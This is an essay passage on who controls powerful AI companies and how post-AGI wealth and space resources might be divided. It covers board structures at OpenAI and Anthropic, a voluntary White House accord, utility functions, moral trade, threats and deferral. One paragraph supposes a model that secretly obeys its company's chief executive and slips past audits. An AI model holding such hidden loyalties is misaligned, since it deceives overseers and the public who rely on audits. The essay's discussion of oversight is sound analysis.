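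*OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before what *OpenAI Report Card* says was the deadline for having a second director who is not on the company's board. If the Foundation's board voted on replacing the company's directors, nine of its 11 members would be voting on their own seats.

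Even a clear legal right to direct a company may not be enough to control it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's charity dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he was back within five days. The employees had this power because the company could not function without them. If AI did their work, their threat would be much weaker. That might make it easier for a board to enforce its decisions, or it might let a chief executive act without the employees' support.

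Anthropic's autumn 2026 prospectus describes a different division of control. Its seven founders will jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each will have one vote on how to use it (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Any four founders can therefore outvote all the other shareholders on these matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board.

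The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to replace directors until a majority of the board was willing to dismiss him. Thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. If that is right, the trust could stop our imaginary chief executive only if enough of his co-founders or staff opposed him. The founders also have a say in choosing directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates them. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister.

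International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes how founder control can end. If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears. With exactly three founders left, two would be a majority and could direct 50.1 per cent of the votes indefinitely.

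At both companies, the table shows, the size of a financial stake is a poor guide to control.

| Holder | Financial stake | Control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | Appoints all the company's directors |
| Microsoft | 27% of OpenAI | Appoints none of them |
| Anthropic's founders, through their special share | None from this share, though each also owns more than 240 million ordinary shares | 50.1% of general votes |
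| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's board |
| Google and Amazon | Shares in Anthropic | No votes, except where the law requires them |
| Ordinary shareholders of Anthropic | Shares in Anthropic | 49.9% of general votes between them |

The Foundation could even sell its whole stake and still control OpenAI's board, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. At Anthropic, employees who are not founders get special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi, so they gain influence by pledging to give wealth away. If the trust has its full five members, 23 people hold the main rights to choose directors at these two companies: 11 at the Foundation, seven founders and five trustees. Buying a tenth of either company on the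 stock market would not give someone these rights.

Governments can learn about some changes in advance. The Foundation must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special stock or a move out of the state. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, will also get advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Notice gives officials time to go to court, but it doesn't let them veto a change. An edit to a model's instructions would not trigger California's requirement.

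Officials can also use their ordinary powers to investigate AI companies. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). A government can also try to change a company's conduct without a seat on its board, as the federal government did when it pressured Anthropic over military sales (see the previous section).

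### What the White House accord adds

In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promises to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and to make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed.

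Both companies above already had a safety committee. An outside audit could add to this, because an auditor might discover a change that employees had hidden or were afraid to report. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or require a particular testing method. It is also voluntary, so it wouldn't stop a company from choosing an undemanding auditor.

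The audits could also miss a model that secretly obeyed a company's chief executive. The signatories promise controls to ensure that "their technology behaves as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and such a model would be behaving as the chief executive intended. An auditor who compared the model's behaviour with the company's published instructions would be more likely to catch it. The companies have agreed to meet and set common standards, so they could make that comparison part of every audit.

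Even then, the auditor would report to a committee of directors, and the accord doesn't change who chooses the directors. The Foundation chooses them at OpenAI, and the trust and the founders share that power at Anthropic. At xAI, a committee would be independent only if it were independent of Musk, who controls the parent company.

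## How to judge how much the size of a share matters

Suppose that property survives, that the people who direct AI don't interfere with it, and that the division of wealth at full automation is permanent. People with small shares would then always have less than others. They might lose anything from some pride to most of the life they could have had, depending on what extra resources can do for someone who is already rich by present standards.

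### The case that a small share is enough

Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten that even under an oligarchy "you'll be fine". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so Alexander joked that the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. A moon is a low estimate, because if Amodei owned one galaxy of 400 billion stars and divided a tenth of it among eight billion people, each would get five stars.

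The joke annoyed some readers, and Alexander restated the argument with numbers in a later Astral Codex Ten post. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. Someone with no savings stays as well off as today if charities and governments redistribute 1 per cent of all wealth. After millionfold growth, which he associates with settling the solar system, 0.0001 per cent is enough. Americans now redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government. He doubts that the well-off people he was writing for would gain much more than pride from turning a six-figure fortune into an eight-figure one. He still advises having some savings, because AI may take some people's jobs long before growth has made everyone rich.

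For people without savings, the argument tacitly assumes that the owners give something away or a government makes them. The 25 per cent comes from governments that need voters and taxpayers, and full automation might end that need. Charity is even less certain. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) estimates that billionaires give away about 50 billion dollars a year, or 6 per cent of their income if their wealth earns 5 per cent. Richer people don't clearly give a larger fraction than others, so the fraction may not rise much as fortunes grow.

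After millionfold growth, though, even a much smaller fraction would meet Alexander's target if it reached everyone. But donors choose who benefits, and if a thousand owners each gave a tenth of their wealth to their home towns, most of the world would get nothing from them. Laine, whose essay Alexander was answering, also isn't very worried about material comfort. He thinks the few wealthy Americans who care about the rest of the world might be able to end poverty there.

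Prices are another difficulty. In his reply to Laine in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects anything in fixed supply, including land on Earth, to become far more valuable. Someone whose savings had grown to 2.5 million dollars might be able to afford almost any machine-made product but not a flat in the town where she grew up.

### The case that resources buy years of life

A forum post criticizing the epilogue of *AI 2040* argues that a share should be judged by how long it can keep its owner alive, rather than by the comfort it provides. A second mansion adds little to a person's life, but more energy could prolong it, since living and thinking use energy. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. If people have learned to repair their bodies indefinitely or run their minds on computers, the owner of a thousand galaxies will therefore live roughly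 a thousand times as long as the owner of one. The post compares this to rich countries today, where famine is rare but people still die of homelessness and illnesses that money could have treated.

This argument assumes that years of life increase in proportion to resources. Over its lifetime, a star like the Sun gives off enough energy to supply one person with 10 kilowatts, roughly what an American uses today, for about 4 × 10³² years. A galaxy of 400 billion such stars could supply her for about 10⁴⁴ years. She would probably die of something else before the energy ran out. If she had a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fatal accident each year, she could expect to live a trillion years whether she owned one galaxy or a thousand.

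Someone with a larger share could use the extra energy to make herself safer, or to think faster and fit more experience into each year. Signals take time to cross a mind, which limits how fast one mind can run. Beyond that limit she could run copies of herself, though people disagree about whether a copy's years would count as hers. MacAskill and Moorhouse see nothing incoherent in valuing 2,000 blissful copies twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. A person with such preferences could keep benefiting from more galaxies almost without limit.

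### One galaxy or a thousand

Most of the disagreement is therefore about the shape of utility, meaning how the value of a holding to its owner changes with its size. One way to measure this is to ask what gamble a person would accept. Suppose she can have one galaxy for certain, or a gamble that gives her a thousand galaxies with probability *p* and otherwise leaves her with what an average person has today. If *u* is her utility and today's resources count as zero, she is indifferent when

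*p* = *u*(1 galaxy) / *u*(1,000 galaxies).

With linear utility, *p* is 0.1 per cent. With logarithmic utility, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of utility. A galaxy of 400 billion Suns gives off about 7 × 10³⁰ times as much light as an average person's share (one eight-billionth) of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That is nearly 31 tenfold increases, and a thousand galaxies would add three more, so *p* is about 31/34, or 91 per cent.

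Utility can also be bounded, so that no amount of resources can raise it above a certain level. A simple form is *x*/(*x* + *c*), where *x* is the holding and *c* is the holding that gives half the maximum utility.

| Utility | One galaxy as a share of the value of a thousand |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1% |
| Logarithmic | 91% |
| Bounded, half the maximum at one star | Almost 100% |
| Bounded, half the maximum at one galaxy | 50% |
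| Bounded, half the maximum at a thousand galaxies | 0.2% |

Alexander is right if utility is logarithmic or reaches its bound early, and his critic is right if it is linear. Knowing only that utility is bounded doesn't settle which of them is right, because a high enough bound makes almost no difference at the scale of a thousand galaxies.

Someone with linear utility would give up a guaranteed galaxy for a 1-in-500 chance of a thousand galaxies, even though she would almost certainly end up with no more than people have now. Probably few people would take that gamble. So Alexander seems closer to right about what most people want for themselves, although nobody has reliable intuitions about lives of 10⁴⁴ years.

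The shape of utility also affects the case for redistribution. Suppose one person owns a thousand galaxies and another owns one, and a government moves one galaxy from the first to the second. With linear utility, the total stays the same, because the poorer owner gains exactly what the richer one loses. With logarithmic utility, the poorer owner gains about 690 times as much as the richer one loses. The lifespan argument therefore makes a small share look like a terrible loss to its owner, but it gives no reason to think that an equal division would produce more life in total. Its supporters would have to argue that the unequal division is unfair. With logarithmic utility, redistribution does more good, even though a small share is a much smaller loss to its owner.

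### Rank, dependence and cruelty

None of these functions includes a person's position relative to others. Alexander accepts that it might grate if a neighbour had "a 20% bigger moon" for ever. Growth can't fix this, because it doesn't change who ranks above whom. He advises competing for something other than money. He expects future historians to study the generation around the transition in great detail. He compares its members to St Veronica, who is still famous for handing Jesus a cloth, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem.

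This may console people alive now, but it does little for people born later. The best case in the passage of Laine's essay that Alexander quotes is a much richer and almost static Norway. Everyone lives well, but social mobility is "extinct": people without capital can no longer affect the wider world, and anyone important owes their importance to something that they or someone close to them did before AGI. Equalising wealth could not give everyone a high rank either, but it might allow ranks to change.

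Alexander also suggests that rich and poor might rarely meet. There are only about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in our galaxy, so the rich could all live on one exclusive planet, and most other people would know only neighbours as wealthy as themselves. That could reduce envy, but it would not help people whose planet belonged to someone they had never met.

Suppose two women live equally well on neighbouring moons. One owns her moon, and the other lives on a moon whose owner can evict her whenever he likes. If he never does, the two women's consumption is identical for life. But the second woman may avoid criticising him, and she has to hope that his heirs are as kind as he is. Political philosophers call this domination, meaning that someone has arbitrary power over her whether or not he uses it.

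Some owners would use their power over other people. Alexander's calculation assumes fortunes so large that even slight generosity from their owners would provide enough for everyone. But with the same resources, even a slight wish to humiliate people could do enormous harm. If a thousand owners each ruled ten million people and 1 per cent of the owners were cruel, 100 million people would live under cruel rulers. Past tyrants usually had enemies to fear, so their record is an uncertain guide to how a completely secure ruler would behave.

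How much the size of a share matters depends largely on whether people can leave. Alexander imagines plutocrats who each rule a planet as an immortal god-king and have to compete for subjects by offering better conditions. This could work if residents are free to leave and have somewhere to go, but an owner who controlled all the ships could stop them. Alexander considers rule by a tiny number of people a serious danger, but he sees it as a problem of democracy and freedom, not personal poverty. That distinction is reasonable, but it means "you'll be fine" is a claim only about income.

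### From one person's comfort to the whole future

Even if everyone is comfortable, it matters who owns the rest, and the usual mistake in this debate is to argue otherwise. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 20 billion galaxies, containing some 10²² stars. Giving ten billion people a star each would use one trillionth of those stars. Even if all these people had everything they wanted, we still wouldn't know how the owners of the remaining stars would use them.

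How much those stars matter also depends on how the moral value of the whole future, rather than one person's satisfaction, increases with resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with Earth's nature restored. Someone who thinks the future could hardly be better than this has a bounded moral view, and can be fairly indifferent to who owns distant galaxies as long as nobody does anything terrible there. If moral value is linear in resources, even an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve only about one twenty-billionth of the possible value.

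The same person can want no more than one star for herself and also think that twice as many flourishing lives would be twice as good. Her own comfort is then almost irrelevant to how well she thinks the future has gone.

Conversely, the enormous moral value of 20 billion galaxies doesn't show that a person who owns only one of them has a bad life.

### Trade between people with different values

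On a linear view, where value is proportional to the number of galaxies used well, spreading ownership does not by itself raise the expected value, even if only a few people would use distant galaxies well. Suppose one person in a thousand would use them well, by whatever standard is correct, and everyone else would waste them. If one randomly chosen person owns everything, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all the galaxies will be used well. If eight billion people own equal shares, about 0.1 per cent of the galaxies will be. The expected number of galaxies used well is the same in both cases.

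Trade can make the size of a share matter less. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) argued that people with conflicting moral views can cooperate to reach an outcome that is better by each side's standards. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, applies this idea to the far future and gives the analogy of a millionaire who loves Roman coins. He may be able to buy most of the coins that show Julius Caesar, despite owning a tiny part of the world's wealth, because other people care about them much less than he does.

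In the same way, most people might want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as many flourishing lives as possible, wherever they are. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have nearly everything else, and both would get almost all they wanted. If the one person in a thousand could acquire 90 per cent of the galaxies in this way, equal ownership would put at least 90 per cent to good use. A single random owner would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of being the right kind of person. With 23 owners, the number of people who hold the main rights to choose directors at OpenAI and Anthropic, the chance of having at least one such person would be 2.3 per cent.

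MacAskill and Moorhouse think concentrated power could block a very good future mainly because a small group of owners may include no one with the right values, and people who care about something can't trade for it if they own nothing.

Trade also needs differences in what people want. It works well if some people care about nearby stars and others don't mind the distance, or if some want resources soon and others can wait. Two groups could also share resources by creating something that satisfies both, such as a society whose members are very happy and very wise. The gains are much smaller if both sides want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes. Great wealth may make such conflicts more common. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that once people have satisfied their ordinary wants, they will spend mostly on whatever they never get enough of. That could be helping others,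 but it could also be shrines to themselves or bigger works of art than a rival's.

People who want to trade still need enforceable contracts, which superintelligence might provide, and laws that allow the exchange. A majority could ban the things a minority values most. For example, a ban on selling claims to space, meant to protect small owners, would also stop the minority from buying distant galaxies that nobody else wanted.

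### Paying for things that everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of trade that can work even when everyone's utility is linear. Its example has ten billion people, 100 trillion dollars of wealth, and three goods that each cost a dollar per unit. Each person's utility is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is personal comforts, *y* is something only that person values, such as simulations of himself, and *g* is something everyone values slightly, such as new civilisations of flourishing people.

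A single ruler buys comforts until another dollar of them is worth less than 0.025 to him, which happens at 400 dollars, and spends the rest on simulations of himself. If everyone has an equal 10,000 dollars and acts alone, each person also spends 400 dollars on comforts and the rest on simulations. But if they can agree that everyone will pay for the shared good, then whenever one person gives a dollar, everyone else does too, and together they buy ten billion dollars' worth of it. That is worth 0.05 to each person, twice as much as a dollar of simulations, so everyone spends 100 dollars on comforts and 9,900 on the shared good.

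Each person here values simulations of himself five billion times as much as the shared good, so the agreement is attractive only if there are more than five billion equal owners. The real ratio could be much lower. Forethought finds a ratio of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. At a ratio of 1,000, a few thousand equal owners would be enough. That is still a strong reason to avoid a dictator or a small committee, but the agreement may not require anything close to equality among billions of people.

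Very large shares could still be an obstacle. If everyone pays the same fraction of their wealth, someone who owns a share *s* of everything gets 1/*s* dollars of the shared good for each dollar he pays. At a ratio of 1,000, anyone who owned more than 0.1 per cent of the total would prefer to stay out.

People with small shares would be tempted to stay out too, since they could enjoy the shared good while others paid for it. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. It doubts that voluntary contracts would solve the problem, partly because people might use advanced technology to change their own values and avoid paying.

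The result also depends on people's utility functions. If people always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods, as their behaviour today may suggest, coordination would not make them spend more. With some utility functions, spreading wealth more widely reduces spending on shared goods.

### Threats

Bargaining also makes extortion possible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her some of his galaxies. Bob would then probably prefer a world without Alice, whether or not he gives in. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat to show that she means it.

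The damage from carrying out threats depends on how heavily bad things count relative to good ones. If people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats, and bad things count as much as good ones, the value of the future falls from 100 to 98. If bad things count a hundred times as much, it falls to −1, which is worse than an empty future. Some bounded moral views are far more sensitive to such threats, because they cap the value of good things but not the harm of bad ones.

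The risk of threats is the best argument against spreading ownership, because a sole owner has nobody to extort him and no need to extort anybody. But nobody could stop a sole owner who was cruel. A strong legal system that protected many owners from threats would avoid both dangers, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that people with very different values could agree on one or keep it stable. They haven't studied the problem closely, and there is little public work on it, partly because researchers worry that writing about threats could make them more likely.

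## How to tell what must be decided early and what can wait

A sensible division of space resources depends on how much of the universe people could reach, whether a copy of a person would count as a second person, and whether a legal system could protect many owners from threats. Nobody knows these things yet. The decision could be left to later people with better advice, but only if they will still have a choice.

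### A test for deferral

Anyone who wants to put off a decision should ask:

1. Will later people be better informed?
2. Will they still be free to choose?
3. Will waiting change who chooses?

People will usually know more later, which is a reason to wait. But they lose the choice if somebody does something irreversible first, such as launching a probe too fast to catch. Even if the choice stays open, the power to make it can shift, for example from parliaments to the few people who direct the most capable AI.

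Invented scores out of 100 can illustrate how these considerations combine. Suppose a rule for dividing up the galaxies would score 30 if people chose it today and 80 if well-informed people chose it later, while a free-for-all would score 5. Waiting is better on average if the chance of avoiding a free-for-all is above one third. If that chance is 60 per cent, waiting scores an average of 50. But if a small committee would choose the rule in half of the cases where a free-for-all is avoided, and its rule would score only 20, the average for waiting falls to 32, hardly more than the score for deciding today.

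Even without the committee, if a treaty against early claims raised the chance of avoiding a free-for-all from 60 to 80 per cent, waiting would be worth 65 points instead of 50, although the treaty would not settle who gets what. So it can be urgent to agree on how and when to decide, while the division itself can wait. The scores also overstate the value of an early decision, because they assume that whoever has power later will respect it.

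### The case for waiting

The best reason to wait is that policymakers may later get much better advice from AI. Alexander, commenting under *On Owning Galaxies*, expects that advice to be extremely good. If he is right, a division of resources that people worked out in 2026 would look amateurish.

Alexander applies the same idea to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China hold AI at about the level of the best human minds from the mid-2030s. Around 2040, they give aligned AI the final say over the most dangerous actions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that most of the reasons to hurry are gone by then, and that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence would be safe, people should give them that long.

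Waiting would also lose very few resources. As the universe expands, very roughly one in five billion of the reachable galaxies moves out of reach each year, so a century's delay would lose about 400 of the 20 billion.

A reader criticized the AI Futures Project's scenario because its delegates negotiate a treaty about the cosmos without first waiting for superintelligence to settle the moral questions. The scenario already relies on superintelligence to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery, and the reader argued that an AI that could do that could probably solve the rest of moral philosophy with a little more time. One author replied that handing these problems to the AIs was basically the right move, and that the Epilogue tries to make this clear at the start. The specific rules illustrate what a solution might look like.

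The same author conceded that making AI competent at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. This is the weakest point in the case for waiting. Researchers can test an AI's claims about physics with experiments, but they have no comparable test for its claims about ethics. If the AI were persuasive but had poor judgement, people in the future would be more confident than we are but no better informed.

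People's values may also change while they wait. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity avoids irreversible decisions while it works out what is worth pursuing. Another reader asked whether the scenario was right to dismiss this as a "Long Memetic War", in which ideas would win because they spread well. That danger seems real, but an early treaty wouldn't remove it, since the people who wrote the treaty may also have picked up their ideas that way.

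### The case that waiting favours the first mover

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people can't always leave hard problems to future AI. Once AI can do research, they expect about a century's worth of technological progress within a decade or less. People would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including how to treat digital minds and how to handle a race for resources in space. Waiting for aligned superintelligence won't help with problems that arrive before it does, or with problems that the people who control it don't want to solve.

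MacAskill makes a more general argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He expects path-dependence, the lasting effect of early events on later outcomes, to become much stronger soon, because people will have more control over the future and fewer disruptions will upset their arrangements. His phrase "lock-in escape velocity" would apply to a regime that can entrench itself for only thirty years but uses that time to build an enforcement system that lasts three hundred. The regime would then have three centuries to find a way to entrench itself permanently, so even a regime that looks temporary could determine the long-run outcome.

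Space is the most important example. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that a country or company could turn a brief technological lead into a permanent one by taking unclaimed resources in the solar system. With far more energy than Earth receives, it could outgrow all its rivals without attacking anyone. In an interview that Forethought published, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the United States could use that lead to lock other countries out of space.

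However, one country might become dominant before anyone expands into space. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that Earth alone has enough room for growth to allow this. If so, restrictions on space resources would protect the choice only if someone also prevented any country from gaining a runaway lead on Earth.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) explains that an insurer and a homeowner can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but no insurer will offer it afterward. Similarly, two countries with even chances of winning a race to superintelligence may both prefer a guaranteed half of the galaxies to a gamble on all of them, but once one has won, it has no selfish reason to share.

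For such a deal to help, the countries must dislike risk. If each valued galaxies in strict proportion to their number, an even chance of getting them all would be worth the same as a guaranteed half. The winner must also keep its promise. Unlike a homeowner, who can take an insurer to court, a country that lost the race would have no court strong enough to make the winner keep its promise. AI might one day make promises unbreakable, but that would be too late if it became possible only once a country had won. An early deal therefore depends on the means of binding the winner that exist when both sides sign, and at present those are weak.

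### Rules that keep the choice open

Forethought suggests delaying the settlement of space and large-scale use of its resources. Governments could ban certain claims, require many countries to approve them, or establish a norm against them. Almost nobody in power takes the subject seriously, because they think rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years is vanishingly unlikely. Officials may therefore be less likely to oppose a clause in a new law or treaty that bars anyone from travelling beyond the solar system to acquire resources without international agreement.

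The same essay proposes "if... then" agreements, which would take effect only after a specified event, such as the start of an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI capability as AI improves AI) or the growth of the space economy to 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A sceptic loses nothing by signing such an agreement. If the space economy doubled every six months, it would grow from 1 per cent of today's Earth economy to 100 per cent in about three years and four months, so officials who waited for the 1 per cent trigger before working out how to enforce the rules would probably be too late. A numerical trigger is still better than a phrase like "the start of an intelligence explosion", because the company or country in the lead could keep denying that the explosion had started.

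Laws could also expire unless someone renewed them. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The member countries began with interim agreements, opened negotiations on permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries joined more readily because the first terms, which favoured the United States, were temporary. But if AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, a process that takes nine years would span ninety years' worth of change. One adjustment Forethought mentions is to let a law expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computing.

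The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens after it. Suppose a treaty gives several countries the use of particular asteroids for 20 years. When the term ends, those countries must persuade everyone else to renew the grant. If the treaty instead bans all claims on asteroids for 20 years, the country with the most rockets only has to refuse a renewal, and then it can take what it likes. Expiry dates therefore suit grants of resources, but a ban on taking resources should last until the parties agree on a replacement.

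### What AI 2040 proposes

The *AI 2040* material on space is in an Epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement. After superintelligence arrives, delegates negotiate a treaty about everything beyond the solar system. The main features, which the supplement partly presents as options, are these:

- People in general receive claims on space. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement describes them as tickets, each worth about a ten-billionth of everything within reach.
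- Holders can sell their claims, including in exchange for assets on Earth. The supplement considers a waiting period before the first sale, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic.
- A tenth of the resources goes to people who behaved altruistically.
- Not everything has to go at once. One option is to distribute 10 per cent now, 10 per cent after a century, 10 per cent after a millennium and so on.
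- Universal rights, such as bans on torture and slavery, apply everywhere, whoever owns the place.

Different parts of this plan pass the deferral test to different degrees.

| Decision | What people may learn by waiting | Danger of waiting | When to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether probes may leave the solar system freely | Which risks they pose | A single launch may start a race | Ban them early, allow them later |
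| Who receives claims | Who counts as a person, and how much is within reach | Those in power may keep everything | Agree early that everyone gets something, fix the shares later |
| Whether holders may sell | What the claims are worth | Early sales are hard to reverse | Forbid sale at first, then review |
| Who counts as an altruist | Whose actions really helped | The promise can't affect behaviour before anyone makes it | Promise early, judge late |
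| The exact limits of universal rights | Which beings can suffer, and how | Owners may abuse people or AIs before a definition exists | Ban clear cases early, settle the rest later |

The last row is close to the position of the supplement, which expects that finding the precise limits of the bans will take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence). One question to settle is what exactly a negative experience is.

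### Whether holders should be free to sell

*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* accepts giving everyone a claim but objects to letting holders exchange claims for assets on Earth, because it expects the rich to buy up the claims, as happened with Russia's vouchers.

Another reader doubts this would happen, because there may be too little money on Earth to buy more than a small part of the claims. Today's world wealth is about 60,000 dollars per person, or 480 trillion dollars. If all of it were spent on 20 billion galaxies, each would cost 24,000 dollars. At that price, rich buyers with 100 trillion dollars to spend could buy about a fifth of the galaxies. If holders insisted on a million dollars per galaxy, the buyers could afford only 0.5 per cent, but at 1,000 dollars they could buy them all and have 80 trillion left.

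So the result depends on the price that holders would accept, which the amount of money in the world doesn't determine. The buyers would also get much of their money back, because sellers would spend it on things made by machines that the buyers own. The buyers could then use that money to buy more claims.

The scenario gives a better reason to expect few sales. Astral Codex Ten reports that everyone in it receives a dividend that reaches 1.6 million dollars a year in 2035, so nobody would have to sell a galaxy to buy food. The rich would also have more to spend. Average wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's own post. If the price of a galaxy rose as much, it would be 4.8 million dollars, or three years' dividend. Some people would surely accept that for a place they will never see. Others would want to keep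 their galaxies. The reader who doubted that there was enough money thought some might like new life there to worship them.

A very low price would make the sales insecure. If a few people had bought nearly everything for less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth, a government a thousand years later would have an easy excuse to declare the sales unfair and reverse them.

*Contra AI 2040* would make the claims inalienable, so holders could not sell them, pledge them for a loan or lease them for a thousand years. It cites as precedents American pensions and Social Security, which people mostly can't sign away, and bans on selling organs. It accepts that this would block some trades that both sides want. But it compares selling a galaxy to selling oneself into slavery, which the law already forbids, because in its view the resources determine how long their owner can live. It also doubts that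 claims would go unused, since an owner could at least mine them and send the output home.

That last reply is reasonable for nearby stars but weak for other galaxies. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so its first shipment would arrive more than five million years after the mining probe left. A ban on all exchange would also prevent most of the moral trade described in the previous section.

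A narrower rule could avoid much of that loss by letting holders swap one claim on space for another, but not for money, land or shares on Earth. Someone who cared little about distance could trade a claim on a nearby star for several distant galaxies. Nobody could openly use a fortune from before AGI to buy claims on space, but someone could privately promise to use his galaxy as a billionaire wished in return for a house. A waiting period has a similar gap unless the law also cancels advance promises to sell after the period ends.

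### Releasing resources in stages

Distributing resources in stages would let people correct one round's mistakes in the next. But if the supplement's intervals kept growing tenfold, the tenth instalment would come after ten billion years, by which time most of the galaxies now within reach would be out of range. A practical schedule would have to finish much sooner.

*Contra AI 2040* suggests that people allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later contest or civic process. This leaves far more undecided than the supplement's version does. Roughly ten million stars lie within 1,000 light-years, out of some 10²² within reach, so the first round would allocate about a millionth of a billionth of the total. That is still one star for every 800 people. Probes from Earth would take at least a thousand years to reach the second shell,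 so people would have about that long to decide who should have it. The plan would fail if someone sent probes straight past the first shell, so it needs an early ban on doing so.

Another reader replied that people would break the process by copying themselves. That could happen if later rounds give equal shares to everyone alive. If one man and all his copies each made one new copy a year, there would be 8.6 billion of him after 33 years, and together they could claim about half of the next round.

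*Contra AI 2040* accepts that people could multiply their claims by copying themselves, and suggests treating all copies of a person as one claimant. But a person could also raise children, or build new AIs, that share his aims without being copies. The paper answers that forcing them to share his aims might violate universal rights. Applying that rule would require distinguishing indoctrination from ordinary upbringing, which courts have never found easy even with human families.

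Governments could avoid the contest by giving each person alive today a fixed share of every future round, to divide among all their copies and descendants. People could then not increase their share by copying themselves. However, everyone's prospects would again depend on who their ancestor was when AGI arrived, which staged release was meant to prevent. I can see no rule that both treats all later people equally and gives nobody a reason to multiply, unless someone limits the number of people.

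Early winners might also control the later rounds. If a few people bought up the first 10 per cent and used it to direct most of the world's AI, they could change the schedule before the second round. The first round therefore needs the strictest limits on concentration, even if it is the smallest.

### Rights, dogma and dictators

Some readers worry more about what owners will do in their galaxies than about how many they have. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, and thought that bans on torture and slavery fell far short of what was needed. Another answered that rights to leave could be added, and that the obvious alternative was an all-out war of ideas. He noted that people used to fight wars over religion, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other arrangements.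 He also expected dogmatic settlers to change their views within a few thousand years at most.

That expectation is based on societies whose members had no superintelligence to keep them orthodox. A third reader asked what would stop people from telling their AI to keep them faithful to their creed, and expected the practice to spread because believers would compete to show loyalty. The reply was that few people would be both that orthodox and farsighted enough, but giving an AI a one-line instruction takes no foresight. A more promising suggestion in the same exchange is a rule that nobody may make a permanent commitment without some understanding of what they are giving up. People could adopt that rule early and work out the details later.

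Dictators are a harder case because a treaty that gave each state a share of space, perhaps in proportion to its population, might let a ruler with obedient AI govern his state's share for as long as it lasted. The ban on torture would protect his subjects from the worst treatment but would not make them free. Giving claims to citizens instead of the state would only partly help, because a ruler who controlled all the AI in his country could tell citizens what to do with their claims.

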